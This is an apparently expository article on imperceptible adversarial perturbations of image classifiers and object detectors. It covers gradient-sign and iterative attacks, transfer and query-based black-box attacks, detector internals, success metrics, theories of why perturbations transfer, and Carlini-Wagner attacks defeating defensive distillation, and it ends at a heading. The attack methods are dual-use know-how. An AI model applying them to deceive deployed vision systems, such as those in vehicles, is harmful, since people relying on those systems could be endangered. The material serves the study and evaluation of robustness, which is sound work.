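# Imperceptible adversarial image changes: why they fool classifiers and carry over unevenly to object detectors and closed systems

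## Adversarial perturbations, classifiers and object detectors

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, computed to make the model give a wrong output. In image recognition, the change can be too small for most people to notice. *Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, 2020), a set of slides that reworks a well-known tutorial, gives the code for a simple example. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labels a photograph of a pig "hog" with a probability of 0.9961. The code then changes each colour value in the photograph by at most 2 units on a scale from 0 to 255, using 30 small steps of computation to choose the changes. The altered photograph still looks like the same pig, but ResNet50 labels it "wombat" with high confidence. A slightly different calculation under the same limit produces the label "airliner".

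Cases like this one are why the field is often summarized by saying that invisible changes fool image classifiers but carry over poorly to object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as label them, and to systems whose internals the attacker cannot see. Whether this summary is right depends a good deal on how its terms are defined.

### Computing a perturbation

A classifier applies a long series of arithmetic operations to an image and a large set of fixed numbers, the weights. A single number, the loss, measures its error on an image. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For the pig image, where the probability of "hog" is 0.9961, the loss is about 0.004. If that probability fell to 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6.

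Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to any number in the chain. Training computes the slopes for the weights and adjusts the weights so that the loss falls. Mądry and Kolter show in *Adversarial Robustness*, the tutorial on which Zhang's slides are based, that an attacker can use the same method on the image. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the slopes for the pixels and adjusts the pixels so that the loss rises. The list of these slopes is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), where θ is the weights, x is the image and y is the correct label. It has one entry per colour value, so 150,528 entries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

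Without some limit the attacker could simply paint an aeroplane over the pig. The limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and most studies state it in the maximum norm: no single colour value may change by more than ε. Zhang's budget is 2/255. Under this rule every value has its own allowance, whatever happens to the others, and so the best plan (as long as the slopes stay roughly constant over such a short distance) is to spend the whole allowance everywhere, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative:

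δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here δ is the perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient only once. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and reduce any change larger than ε to that limit. This is projected gradient descent, and Zhang's 30 steps are a basic version of it. The final image must also be valid, so attacks usually clip every value to the range from 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

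Perturbation budgets from different papers should be compared with care, because the number depends on the scale of the input. Mądry and Kolter multiply their noise by 0.005, which is a little over one unit in 255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues give .007 for an example on the network GoogLeNet. They explain that this matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers, so it is one unit, whereas .007 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be nearly two.

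Some studies instead use the root-mean-square change, which is the square root of the average squared change across all values. If every value changes by 2 units, the root-mean-square and the maximum are both 2. If one value in a hundred changes by 20 units and the rest stay the same, the root-mean-square is still 2, but the maximum is 20 and a viewer might well see specks. A maximum-norm budget therefore also caps the root-mean-square, but a root-mean-square budget allows large local changes.

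Neither number measures human perception. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on vision systems (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), lists several other measures, which are also formulas. The peak signal-to-noise ratio restates the root-mean-square change in decibels (a change of 2 units is about 42 decibels), and structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and structure. In this literature, "imperceptible" usually means that the change stayed under a limit the researchers consider small, and only sometimes that people looked at the pictures and failed to spot the difference.

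### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

The "wombat" result came from an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong output. "Airliner" came from a targeted attack, which seeks one chosen wrong output. The arithmetic differs only slightly. In the one-step version described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a targeted attack changes the image to lower the loss for the chosen label, while an untargeted attack changes it to raise the loss for the true label. Zhang's code does both at once. A targeted attack is harder because only one wrong answer counts, so an attack with a low reported targeted success rate may still have caused many other errors.

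Both of Zhang's attacks needed ResNet50's weights to compute the gradient. An attack that uses the target model's weights and gradients is called a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and says the main reason to study attackers who know this much is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target's weights or gradients. There are two ways to attack under this constraint, and researchers sometimes combine them.

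One route is transfer. The attacker uses white-box methods to compute a perturbation on a surrogate model, which is open to inspection, and hopes the perturbation also works on the target. This can require no contact with the target before the attack.

The other route is a query attack, in which the attacker sends images to the target and adjusts them according to its responses. NIST divides these attacks into score-based and decision-based. In a score-based attack, the target returns confidence scores, and the attacker can estimate the missing gradient by repeatedly making small changes to the image and measuring how the scores change. In a decision-based attack, the target returns only its final label, so most small changes yield no information, and the attacker has to search along the boundary where the label changes. Both attacks are limited in practice by the number of queries they need,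 which a commercial service can meter, charge for or block.

NIST calls an attack grey-box when the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, for example its architecture but not its weights. In transfer experiments, a surrogate that shares its architecture or training data with the target gives the attacker an advantage that an outsider facing a closed commercial system may not have.

### What a classifier and an object detector put out

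ResNet50 returns a single list of probabilities for the whole image, with one entry for each category it was trained to recognize. The probabilities add up to 1, and the category with the highest probability becomes the label. An untargeted attacker only needs to raise the probability of any wrong category above that of the correct one.

An object detector returns a set of boxes, and the number of boxes can vary between images. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe each box as four numbers for its position and size, plus a class label. Many detectors add a confidence score for each class and an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. Training usually combines separate losses for label, objectness and position.

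Object detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers because they produce more kinds of output. An attacker can lower the objectness score until an object disappears from the output, raise it until boxes appear around nothing, or change only a box's label. Boxes can also shrink or shift. An experiment that counts only wrong labels would miss most of these failures, and confusing "person" with "cyclist" in a correctly placed box may matter little for a car that brakes for pedestrians.

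### One image through a two-stage object detector

Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is the standard example of a two-stage detector.

The photograph first passes through the backbone, a network that turns pixels into features. The backbone outputs a coarse grid, typically of about 2,400 positions, and each position holds a list of numbers that describe the surrounding part of the image. With VGG-16, one of the two backbones that Ren and colleagues used, the scores computed at one position depend on a region 228 pixels across, so pixels well outside the car can affect the detector's output for the car.

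A small region proposal network then slides across the grid. At each position it evaluates nine reference boxes called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes about 21,600 for the whole photograph. For each anchor it computes an objectness score and four corrections that shift and stretch the box. The corrections are relative to the anchor's size, so a horizontal correction of 0.25 moves the centre of a 128-pixel-wide anchor by 32 pixels. The width correction is logarithmic, so a value of 0.1 multiplies the width by about 1.105, to roughly 141 pixels.

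Many of these candidate boxes land on the same object because the training rule allows several anchors to count as correct hits for it. The rule uses intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 8,000 square pixels out of 12,000, so their score is 0.67. During training, Ren and colleagues mark an anchor as a hit if it scores above 0.7 against a true box, and as background if it scores below 0.3 against every true box.

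The detector passes the highest-scoring candidate boxes to the second stage; Ren and colleagues report results with 300 per image. The second stage uses the features inside each box to classify it as an object category or "background", and adjusts the box again. Both stages use the same backbone features, so a perturbation that alters those features changes the input to both.

Suppose three boxes now cover the car, with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and one covers the pedestrian, with a score of 0.88. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the 0.95 car box and discarding the other two because they overlap it by more than a set threshold. It leaves the pedestrian's box alone, so the final output is two boxes. If an attacker had spoiled only the top car box, the 0.90 box would have replaced it. According to NIST, detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because the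 attacker must defeat several boxes at different scales.

Other detectors drop parts of this pipeline. One-stage detectors such as SSD and most versions of YOLO skip the separate proposal stage and predict boxes and labels together in a single pass, but they still use non-maximum suppression to remove duplicates. DETR, a transformer-based detector, uses neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced it and treats detection as predicting a whole set of objects at once. DETR produces a fixed number of predictions, 100 for the COCO dataset according to *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023), and most of them are normally labeled "no object". In training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one prediction. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) explains that this pairing teaches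 the network to remove duplicates itself.

DETR does not use non-maximum suppression, so an attack that relies on flooding or confusing that step cannot work that way against it. Object detectors perform the same task but can have different designs, so a result against Faster R-CNN is evidence about another detector only to the extent that the two share the component that failed.

### Counting successes

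Studies usually measure attacks on classifiers by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure the study defines as success. Suppose an attacker alters 200 images that the model had labelled correctly. If the model now mislabels 150 of them, the untargeted success rate is 75%. If 60 of the 200 get the particular label the attacker wanted, the targeted success rate is 30%.

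The measured success of an attack also depends on which starting images are counted. Suppose a model already mislabels 20 images out of 100, and after the attack it mislabels those 20 and 40 more. Its error rate is now 60%, but the attack success rate is 50%, because the attack succeeded on 40 of the 80 images that the model had labeled correctly. Both figures are valid, and papers report both kinds.

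The standard measure for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which covers both labels and positions. Suppose a test set contains four cars and a detector reports four "car" boxes, ranked by confidence. The first, second and fourth boxes match real cars closely enough (often an intersection over union of at least 0.5), the third is wrong, and one car is missed. The precision at each correct box is the share of boxes up to that point in the ranking that are correct, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The missed car counts as zero, so the average over the four cars, called the average precision for "car", is 0.69. If the average precision for "pedestrian" is 0.81, the mean over the two classes is 0.75. Benchmarks differ in the details, and Nguyen and colleagues use the term mAP only for a figure averaged over several overlap thresholds, which also penalizes poorly fitting boxes.

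If an attack erases the second car box and changes nothing else, the ranked list becomes right, wrong, right, with precisions of 1/1 and 2/3 at the correct boxes. The score for "car" falls to 0.42 and mAP to 0.61. The detector now misses one of the three cars it had been finding, though the drop in mAP may look modest. Extra boxes around empty road could cause a similar drop while the detector still found all three cars. Guo and colleagues therefore list more specific measures beside the fall in mAP, including the disappearance rate, which is the share of objects that the detector misses completely after the attack.

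These figures cannot be converted into one another. A 75% success rate against a classifier and a fall in a detector's mAP from 0.75 to 0.61 do not show that the classifier is more vulnerable, and a good part of the apparent gap between classifiers and detectors in the literature could come from this difference in scoring.

### Three comparisons inside one claim

Suppose someone computes a perturbation on ResNet50 with a budget of 8/255, applies it to a picture of a pig, and uploads the result to a company's object-detection service, which still draws a box around the pig with the right label. The service performs a different task from ResNet50 and its weights are hidden, and the company may also have resized or compressed the picture before any model received it. Any of these differences could explain why the attack failed, so this test alone doesn't show that object detectors resist such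 attacks.

To compare classifiers with object detectors, an experimenter has to attack both directly, with the same access and the same budget. Computing a perturbation on a classifier and trying it on a detector instead tests what Guo and colleagues call cross-task transferability. If that perturbation fails, one computed on the detector itself may still fool it easily.

The comparison between a known and a hidden model should hold the task fixed and vary only the attacker's access. Researchers should also specify which surrogate the attacker uses and how many queries the hidden model allows, because a model that resists adversarial images made on one surrogate may be fooled by images made on a more similar one, or by an attack that queries it a few thousand times.

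An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one area, and its pixels can be changed by any amount. A sticker that defeats a detector on the road is therefore no evidence that a change of 8/255 would do so. Likewise, the failure of a tiny digital perturbation once someone prints and photographs it is little evidence about whether stickers work.

A single headline result often mixes several kinds of evidence, which are easiest to weigh when sorted by how researchers obtained them. Experiments with full access to the model come closest to showing whether a damaging perturbation exists within the allowed limit, although a failure may only mean that the attack was weak. Transfer experiments test whether an attacker could find such a perturbation without the model's weights. Tests on commercial services add processing that the experimenter cannot inspect. Tests with printed objects, vehicles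 and robots add cameras, distance, changing light and whatever the rest of the machine does with the model's output.

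## Why tiny changes suffice in theory, and when they should carry over

### The arithmetic of many small steps

Consider a model far simpler than ResNet50. It multiplies each colour value in the image by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score, s = w·x + b. A positive score means "wombat" and a negative score means "hog". An attacker who adds a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, which is the sum of each weight times the change at that input. The best plan is again to change every value by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. Each input then adds ε times the absolute size of its weight, and the score rises by

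Δs = ε · Σ|wᵢ|

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method from this reasoning. The gradient of a linear score with respect to the image is w, so for a linear model the method gives the most damaging perturbation the budget allows.

Suppose the model takes the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image on a scale from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01, and each value can change by at most 2/255, or about 0.0078. One such change raises the score by at most 0.000078, but together they can raise it by about 11.8. A score of −5 would then become 6.8, and with the usual logistic function the probability of "wombat" would rise from 0.7% to 99.9%.

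Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin flip decides the direction of each change, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε times 0.01 times the square root of 150,528, or about 0.03. The attacker's shift is nearly 400 times larger entirely because the attacker knows the signs. This is also why training on random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits with random noise added, and it still misclassified 86.2% of images made with the gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on gradient-sign images lowered that to 17.9%.

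The shift depends heavily on the number of inputs. The digit images have only 784 pixels, so the same weights and budget would produce a shift of 0.06. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a truly linear model that told 3s from 7s and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. However, their budget was a quarter of the full brightness range, a change anyone can see.

The example depends on its assumed weights. If the resolution of every photograph doubles, a real pig also covers four times as many pixels and adds more to the score, so training may settle on smaller weights. More pixels therefore don't necessarily make a model more fragile. The arithmetic does show that a model can fail in this way without any strange or jagged behaviour.

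### The same perturbation on another model

The perturbation computed on the original model, A, can also be applied to a second model, B, with weights of the same size. If the signs of their weights agree at 55% of the inputs, the perturbation raises B's score at those inputs and lowers it at the other 45%. The net shift is a tenth of the original effect, or about 1.2. That is enough to flip an image that B scored at −1, but far too little for one at −5, which would require agreement of about 71%. If each sign has a 50% chance of agreeing, the expected shift is zero, though chance still moves the score by about 0.03 in either direction.

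With this many inputs, 55% agreement is very far from chance. If the signs in the two models were independent coin flips, the share that agreed would typically differ from 50% by only 0.13 percentage points, so 55% is almost 39 standard deviations away. Even weak transfer needs a common cause, and the competing explanations of adversarial perturbations disagree about what it might be.

### Local linearity

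Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks have the same weakness as the linear model because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. On this view, networks that learn the same task resemble the same linear classifier, so they are vulnerable to changes in the same directions.

They tested the idea by making adversarial digits on a maxout network (a deep network built from linear pieces) and showing them to two shallow models. One was a linear softmax classifier, and the other was a radial basis function network, which responds only near certain stored points and is much less linear. When both the maxout network and the shallow model erred, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. They had expected the linear classifier to agree more often.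 But 54.3% is still well above the rate expected from guessing among nine wrong digits, and they concede that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly and concluded that it is false. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each. The paper traced straight lines from images through these regions and found that an image and its gradient-sign version lie in different ones. The line between them also crossed more regions than a line in a random direction.

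That seems right for the strict version, but a looser version still holds because the attack only needs most slopes to keep their sign along the way. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) added the curvature of the loss to the calculation for a small digit classifier and found that the best direction stayed very close to the gradient.

Local linearity implies that adversarial changes will transfer more between models that behave almost linearly, including new architectures, and less to models that do not. It does not predict how closely the weights of two particular networks will agree, and it does not cover models that learn different tasks.

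### The geometry of high-dimensional space

Another family of explanations requires no assumptions about how the model works. Suppose images were spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in 150,528 dimensions, scaled so that each value has a standard deviation of 1. The sphere's radius would be about 388. If a classifier errs on 1% of this surface, a standard theorem guarantees that at least half of all images lie within a distance of about 2.3 of an error, whatever shape the error region has. By comparison, two typical images are about 549 apart. A step of 2.3 spread evenly over all the values changes each by about 0.006 of its standard deviation.

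Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them. It also implies nothing about transfer. Models A and B could each err on 1% of the sphere in unrelated places, and every image would then be close to an error of each model, but in different directions. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists proposed reasons for transfer, including the stronger idea that adversarial images fill dense regions where classifiers with different boundaries can all go wrong. This idea assumes that the models' errors overlap, which the sphere argument does not establish.

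### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the common cause to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, where y is the label, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging changes allowed. Suppose a feature averages +0.5 for cats, labelled +1, and −0.5 for dogs, labelled −1. If the attacker can move it by only 0.1, the average of y·f(x) falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can move it by 2, the average falls to −1.5 and the feature points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn useful features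 whether or not they are robust.

Their main experiment tests whether the fragile kind carries real information. They took a training image, such as a dog, chose another class at random, such as "cat", and computed a small perturbation that made a standard network classify the image as "cat". They labeled the altered image "cat" and repeated the process for the whole training set, so nearly every label in the new set looks wrong to a person. Then they trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network. On a simplified version of the larger ImageNet collection, it was right 87.9% of the time, compared with 96.6%.

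The perturbations might have added faint traces of visible cat features. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in a published reply that Ilyas and colleagues cite, and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses the problem better. It always gave each class the same wrong label, so a network relying on visible shapes would learn to call every dog a cat and would fail on normal photographs. Accuracy fell to 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet version, still far above the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10. It is hard to see how meaningless noise could produce that accuracy.

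In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a robust network relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was fairly resistant to attack. The images had as many pixels as before, so a high number of dimensions alone cannot explain why tiny changes fool classifiers.

A simplified case with two measurements shows why training would favour fragile features. Measurement 1 averages +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Measurement 2 averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement 1 differs only slightly between the classes, but it is the better predictor because it varies so little within each class. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 125 and 1. A typical member of the positive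 class scores 7.25. Lowering measurement 1 by 0.06 reduces the score by 7.5, which makes it negative and flips the answer. Any accurate model trained on the same data will have roughly the same weights, so the same small change will fool it. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version for normally distributed data, in which vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in all directions.

The critics mostly accept the experiment but dispute how much it covers. In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that do not use such features. A network cannot learn to classify normal photographs from them, and they do not transfer. Ilyas and colleagues accept the result and say their claim never excluded other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes up the distinction and calls images that exploit blind spots in one set of weights "adversarial bugs".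 If both kinds exist, an attack with full access to a model will find some of each, so its success rate will overstate how often its images should fool other models.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how alien the features are, proposing that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called useful, reasoning that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. That standard is stricter than accuracy on the original labels. It matters for other tasks because a pattern that helps only to separate ten labels may not help a model that has to find the edges of a car.

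If the features account is right, new architectures that learn more from the mislabelled-looking images should also be easier to fool with perturbations from the original network. Ilyas and colleagues found this pattern in five architectures trained on images made with a ResNet-50, although five is a small sample. The account does not identify the features in advance, so nobody can use it to calculate how much the features of two untested models overlap.

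### Gradient alignment and simple surrogates

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, leave aside where the agreement comes from and ask how to measure it. If the attacker's budget ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the loss is roughly linear over so short a distance, a perturbation computed on a surrogate raises the target's loss by

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓℓ‖ · cos θ

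Here ‖∇ₓℓ‖ is the length of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. In a white-box attack, θ is zero and cos θ is 1. For models A and B above, whose weights are equal in size and agree in sign 55% of the time, cos θ is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, which is why a tenth of the effect carried over.

The formula separates the steepness of the target's loss from the cosine, whereas a transfer rate combines them. A target with a steep loss is easy to fool from almost any surrogate, while a low cosine with one surrogate protects the target only against that surrogate. A company whose service resists a perturbation from ResNet50 cannot tell from this result alone whether the service has a flat loss or only a low cosine with ResNet50.

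Demontis and colleagues add that the surrogate's loss should be stable. A complex model that fits its training data closely has a loss with many local peaks, and an attacker may climb one that the target's loss lacks. To test this, they trained classifiers to tell 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 images for surrogates and targets, and never queried the targets. For all five learning algorithms they tried, perturbations transferred better from a simpler, more strongly regularized surrogate (regularization penalizes large weights) than from a complex one. Simple surrogates did about as well with only a fifth of the training images, and results for Android malware detectors showed the same trend.

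Perturbations made on simple surrogates had to be larger, which makes them harder to hide. The models were also small, with two hidden layers of 50 units each in the neural networks for the digits. More recent work on larger image models is at least consistent with the idea. In a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, repeated small steps did better than a single step on the surrogate but worse on all seven other standard architectures, as expected if the extra steps fit the perturbation to the surrogate's own bumps. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations transfer more widely when the surrogate was trained on adversarial images, and attributes this to these surrogates relying on more general features. It also found strong transfer without such training between close relatives, such as a smaller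 and a larger version of the same network.

Computing the cosine requires the target's gradient, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. For companies that test their own models, Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, suggest scoring how similarly two networks respond to the same images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The company would then attack its model using both high-scoring and low-scoring surrogates. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well this would cover the real risk.

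### Shared directions, and a case where transfer fails

A perturbation can cause an error without following the gradient exactly. If a fraction α of the best possible effect is enough, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each achieve it. For example, if a fifth of the full effect is enough, there can be up to 25 such directions. Tramèr and colleagues used this result to count how many directions two models have in common.

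For two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, an average of about 44 directions per image fooled the source network, and about 25 of those also fooled the other network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the other network 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, the type most image classifiers used at the time, about 15 directions fooled the source and only about 2 transferred. The often-repeated figure of 25 shared dimensions therefore comes from one pair of simple networks. The budget also allowed large changes, equal to an average of about 18% of the brightness range at every pixel. *PubDef* (2023) examined 264 perturbations of each of three CIFAR-10 images and found some evidence of similar structure among perturbations made on robustly trained models.

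Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries. For one pair of digit networks, the nearest error in the adversarial direction was 1.64 away on average, and the two boundaries were only 0.32 apart. A perturbation that goes a little further than needed to cross one boundary will usually cross both. This suggests that a minimal perturbation should transfer badly and a slightly larger one much better, so a tight limit on perturbation size hurts transfer more than it hurts a direct attack.

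Some of this overlap appears even without a surrogate model. The team subtracted the average image of a 7 from the average image of a 3, scaled the difference to a fixed length, and added it to every picture. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, and a deep network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. Because the perturbation came from the data alone, the result supports Ilyas and colleagues' view that shared weaknesses originate in the data.

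But models trained on the same data do not always share weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues added a marker to two central pixels of each digit, so that the two values had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model cannot use this rule, but a quadratic model can classify the digits with it because it multiplies pixels together. Before the marker was added, more than 60% of perturbations transferred between the two models. Afterwards, a small perturbation could still fool the model it was made for, but it did not transfer to the other. A closed system can therefore resist a transferred perturbation and still be just as vulnerable to a direct one. The marker was artificial, and the paper leaves open whether any real dataset behaves like this.

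### From one task to another

All of these arguments concern models that learn the same labels. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) show how much the arguments depend on this condition. They consider two networks that give identical outputs for every image, but the internal space of one is a rotated version of the other's. Any change to the pixels has the same effect on both networks. But when a change is added directly to the internal numbers, with 512 of them and a random rotation, its effect on the second network is typically about 3.5% of its effect on the first, and is as likely to help as to harm.

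Ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random initialization behaved much as the theory implies. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used to compute them. Perturbations of internal features mostly failed to carry over, though some worked at the earliest layer. The test used pixel budgets of at least a quarter of the range, so its results are evidence about the mechanism but not about imperceptible changes.

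The guarantee for pixel changes no longer applies when moving from a classifier to an object detector, because the two compute different functions. They may still share a backbone, since engineers often start a detector's backbone from weights that a classifier has already learned. A perturbation that disturbs the features this backbone computes could then disturb the detector too. If the detector learned its backbone separately, the two may still respond to the same patterns in the data, but the theory does not determine how strongly.

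Classifiers and detectors also differ in their outputs. A classifier's loss has no term for an object's location, so an attack on it isn't designed to move a box. Each of a detector's candidate boxes also has its own gradient. Suppose an attacker with full access wants to suppress 100 boxes whose gradients have equal length and are all perpendicular to one another. Under a Euclidean budget, one perturbation can lower every score by at most a tenth of the amount it could lower a single box's score. Boxes that overlap on the same car use many of the same features, so their gradients probably point in similar directions, and the real penalty should be smaller. An attack on the detector itself can adapt to these gradients, but a perturbation made for a classifier has a fixed direction. Its effect on each box depends on the cosine of the angle between that direction and the box's gradient, which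 none of these theories predicts.

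## Experiments on classifiers with full access to the model

Researchers found small adversarial perturbations before anyone had a good theory of them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image and a wrong label and looked for the closest image to which the network would give that label. They had the network's weights, but the exact problem was too hard to solve, so they minimized a sum instead:

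c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

Here x is the image, r is the perturbation, l is the wrong label, and every value of x + r must stay between 0 and 1. The constant c sets how heavily larger perturbations are penalized. A search over c, using the standard optimization routine L-BFGS to solve the problem at each value, found a small perturbation that still produced the label l.

Szegedy and colleagues used the method to make AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, classify randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich". The root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, or about 1.7 units on the scale from 0 to 255. They report finding an adversarial image for every network and sample they tried.

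They also compared the perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits, and the results fit the linear arithmetic. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, perturbations averaging 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training digits to 0%. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. Even with noise of 1, the full distance from black to white, a classifier still got 51% of the digits right, though a person could hardly read them.

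The same experiments contain an early hint that making a classifier harder to fool lowers its accuracy. A linear classifier with a light penalty on large weights had a test error of 7.4%, and fooling it took an average change of 0.062. With a very heavy penalty, fooling it took an average change of 0.14, but its test error rose to 20%.

The main advantage of Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method over the slow L-BFGS was that it needed only one gradient. Their experiments also showed that a network could be very confident in its errors. On the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, a network misclassified 87.15% of images whose pixel values had each been changed by at most about a fifth of the pixels' standard deviation, and it gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. A system that discards low-confidence answers would therefore have caught few of these errors.

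### How small the change can be

A one-step attack gives only a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) estimated it much more accurately, mainly by replacing the cross-entropy loss. They found that the slope of that loss for a chosen wrong label averaged about one millionth near the original image and one half near the closest adversarial image. No single value of c, the weight on the loss relative to the size of the change, works well over that range, so an attack either fails to start or overshoots.

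Their replacement uses the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities in its last step. If Zᵢ is the logit of label i and t is the target label, the attack minimizes the size of the perturbation plus c times

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zₜ , −κ )

The inner part measures how far the target label is behind the leading label. It reaches zero when the two are level, and κ sets how far ahead the target must get before the attack stops increasing its lead. Logits work much better than probabilities here. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9), which gives some support to the looser version of the linear explanation.

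For the maximum norm, the attack penalizes every change above a threshold, lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes fit under it, and repeats until it can't lower the threshold any more. Carlini and Wagner also rounded the results to whole units before counting successes. Earlier studies had mostly ignored rounding, which hardly matters for a change of 25 units but can undo a change of one.

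They ran the attacks on 1,000 photographs that Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, had labelled correctly. The table gives the average maximum change in units of 255, with the success rate in brackets. The averages cover successful attacks only.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random wrong label | Hardest wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1.0 (100%) | 16 (2%) | none (0%) |
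| Repeated gradient steps | 1.0 (100%) | 2.6 (99%) | 7.7 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.0 (100%) | 1.5 (100%) | 2.6 (100%) |

When an attacker only needs the classifier to make some error, even the crudest method works with a change of one unit per pixel, the smallest an 8-bit image can store. The better methods are worth the extra effort when the attacker wants one particular label. Carlini and Wagner write that they could produce any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, but their averages suggest that this holds for the easier labels and that the harder ones need changes of two or three units.

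These averages also limit how accurate an ordinary classifier can be as the budget grows. At a budget ε, the network is still right about an image only if the nearest error is more than ε away. If that distance were over 4 units for more than about a quarter of the photographs, the average would exceed 1. So Inception v3, which starts at 100% on these photographs, can keep at most about 50% accuracy at 2/255, 25% at 4/255 and 13% at 8/255. Its true accuracy is probably much lower, because these limits assume the most favourable spread of distances that the average allows.

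The smallest changes that Carlini and Wagner found averaged about 2 units for CIFAR-10 pictures but 33 for digits. Many of the best-known early results concern digits, so they are weak evidence about imperceptible changes.

### A defence that hid the gradient

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation. This defence trains one network, divides its logits by a large constant to get softer probabilities, and trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image tested.

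The defence seems to have blocked older attacks by making the second network extremely confident. Suppose the correct label's logit is 20 above the next one. The wrong label then has a probability of about two in a billion, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct label's probability to exactly 1, and the slope of the loss becomes zero. The older attacks followed this slope, so they had no direction to move in. But the nearby errors were still there, and the gap in the logits still shrinks when the right pixels change.

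### Projected gradient descent

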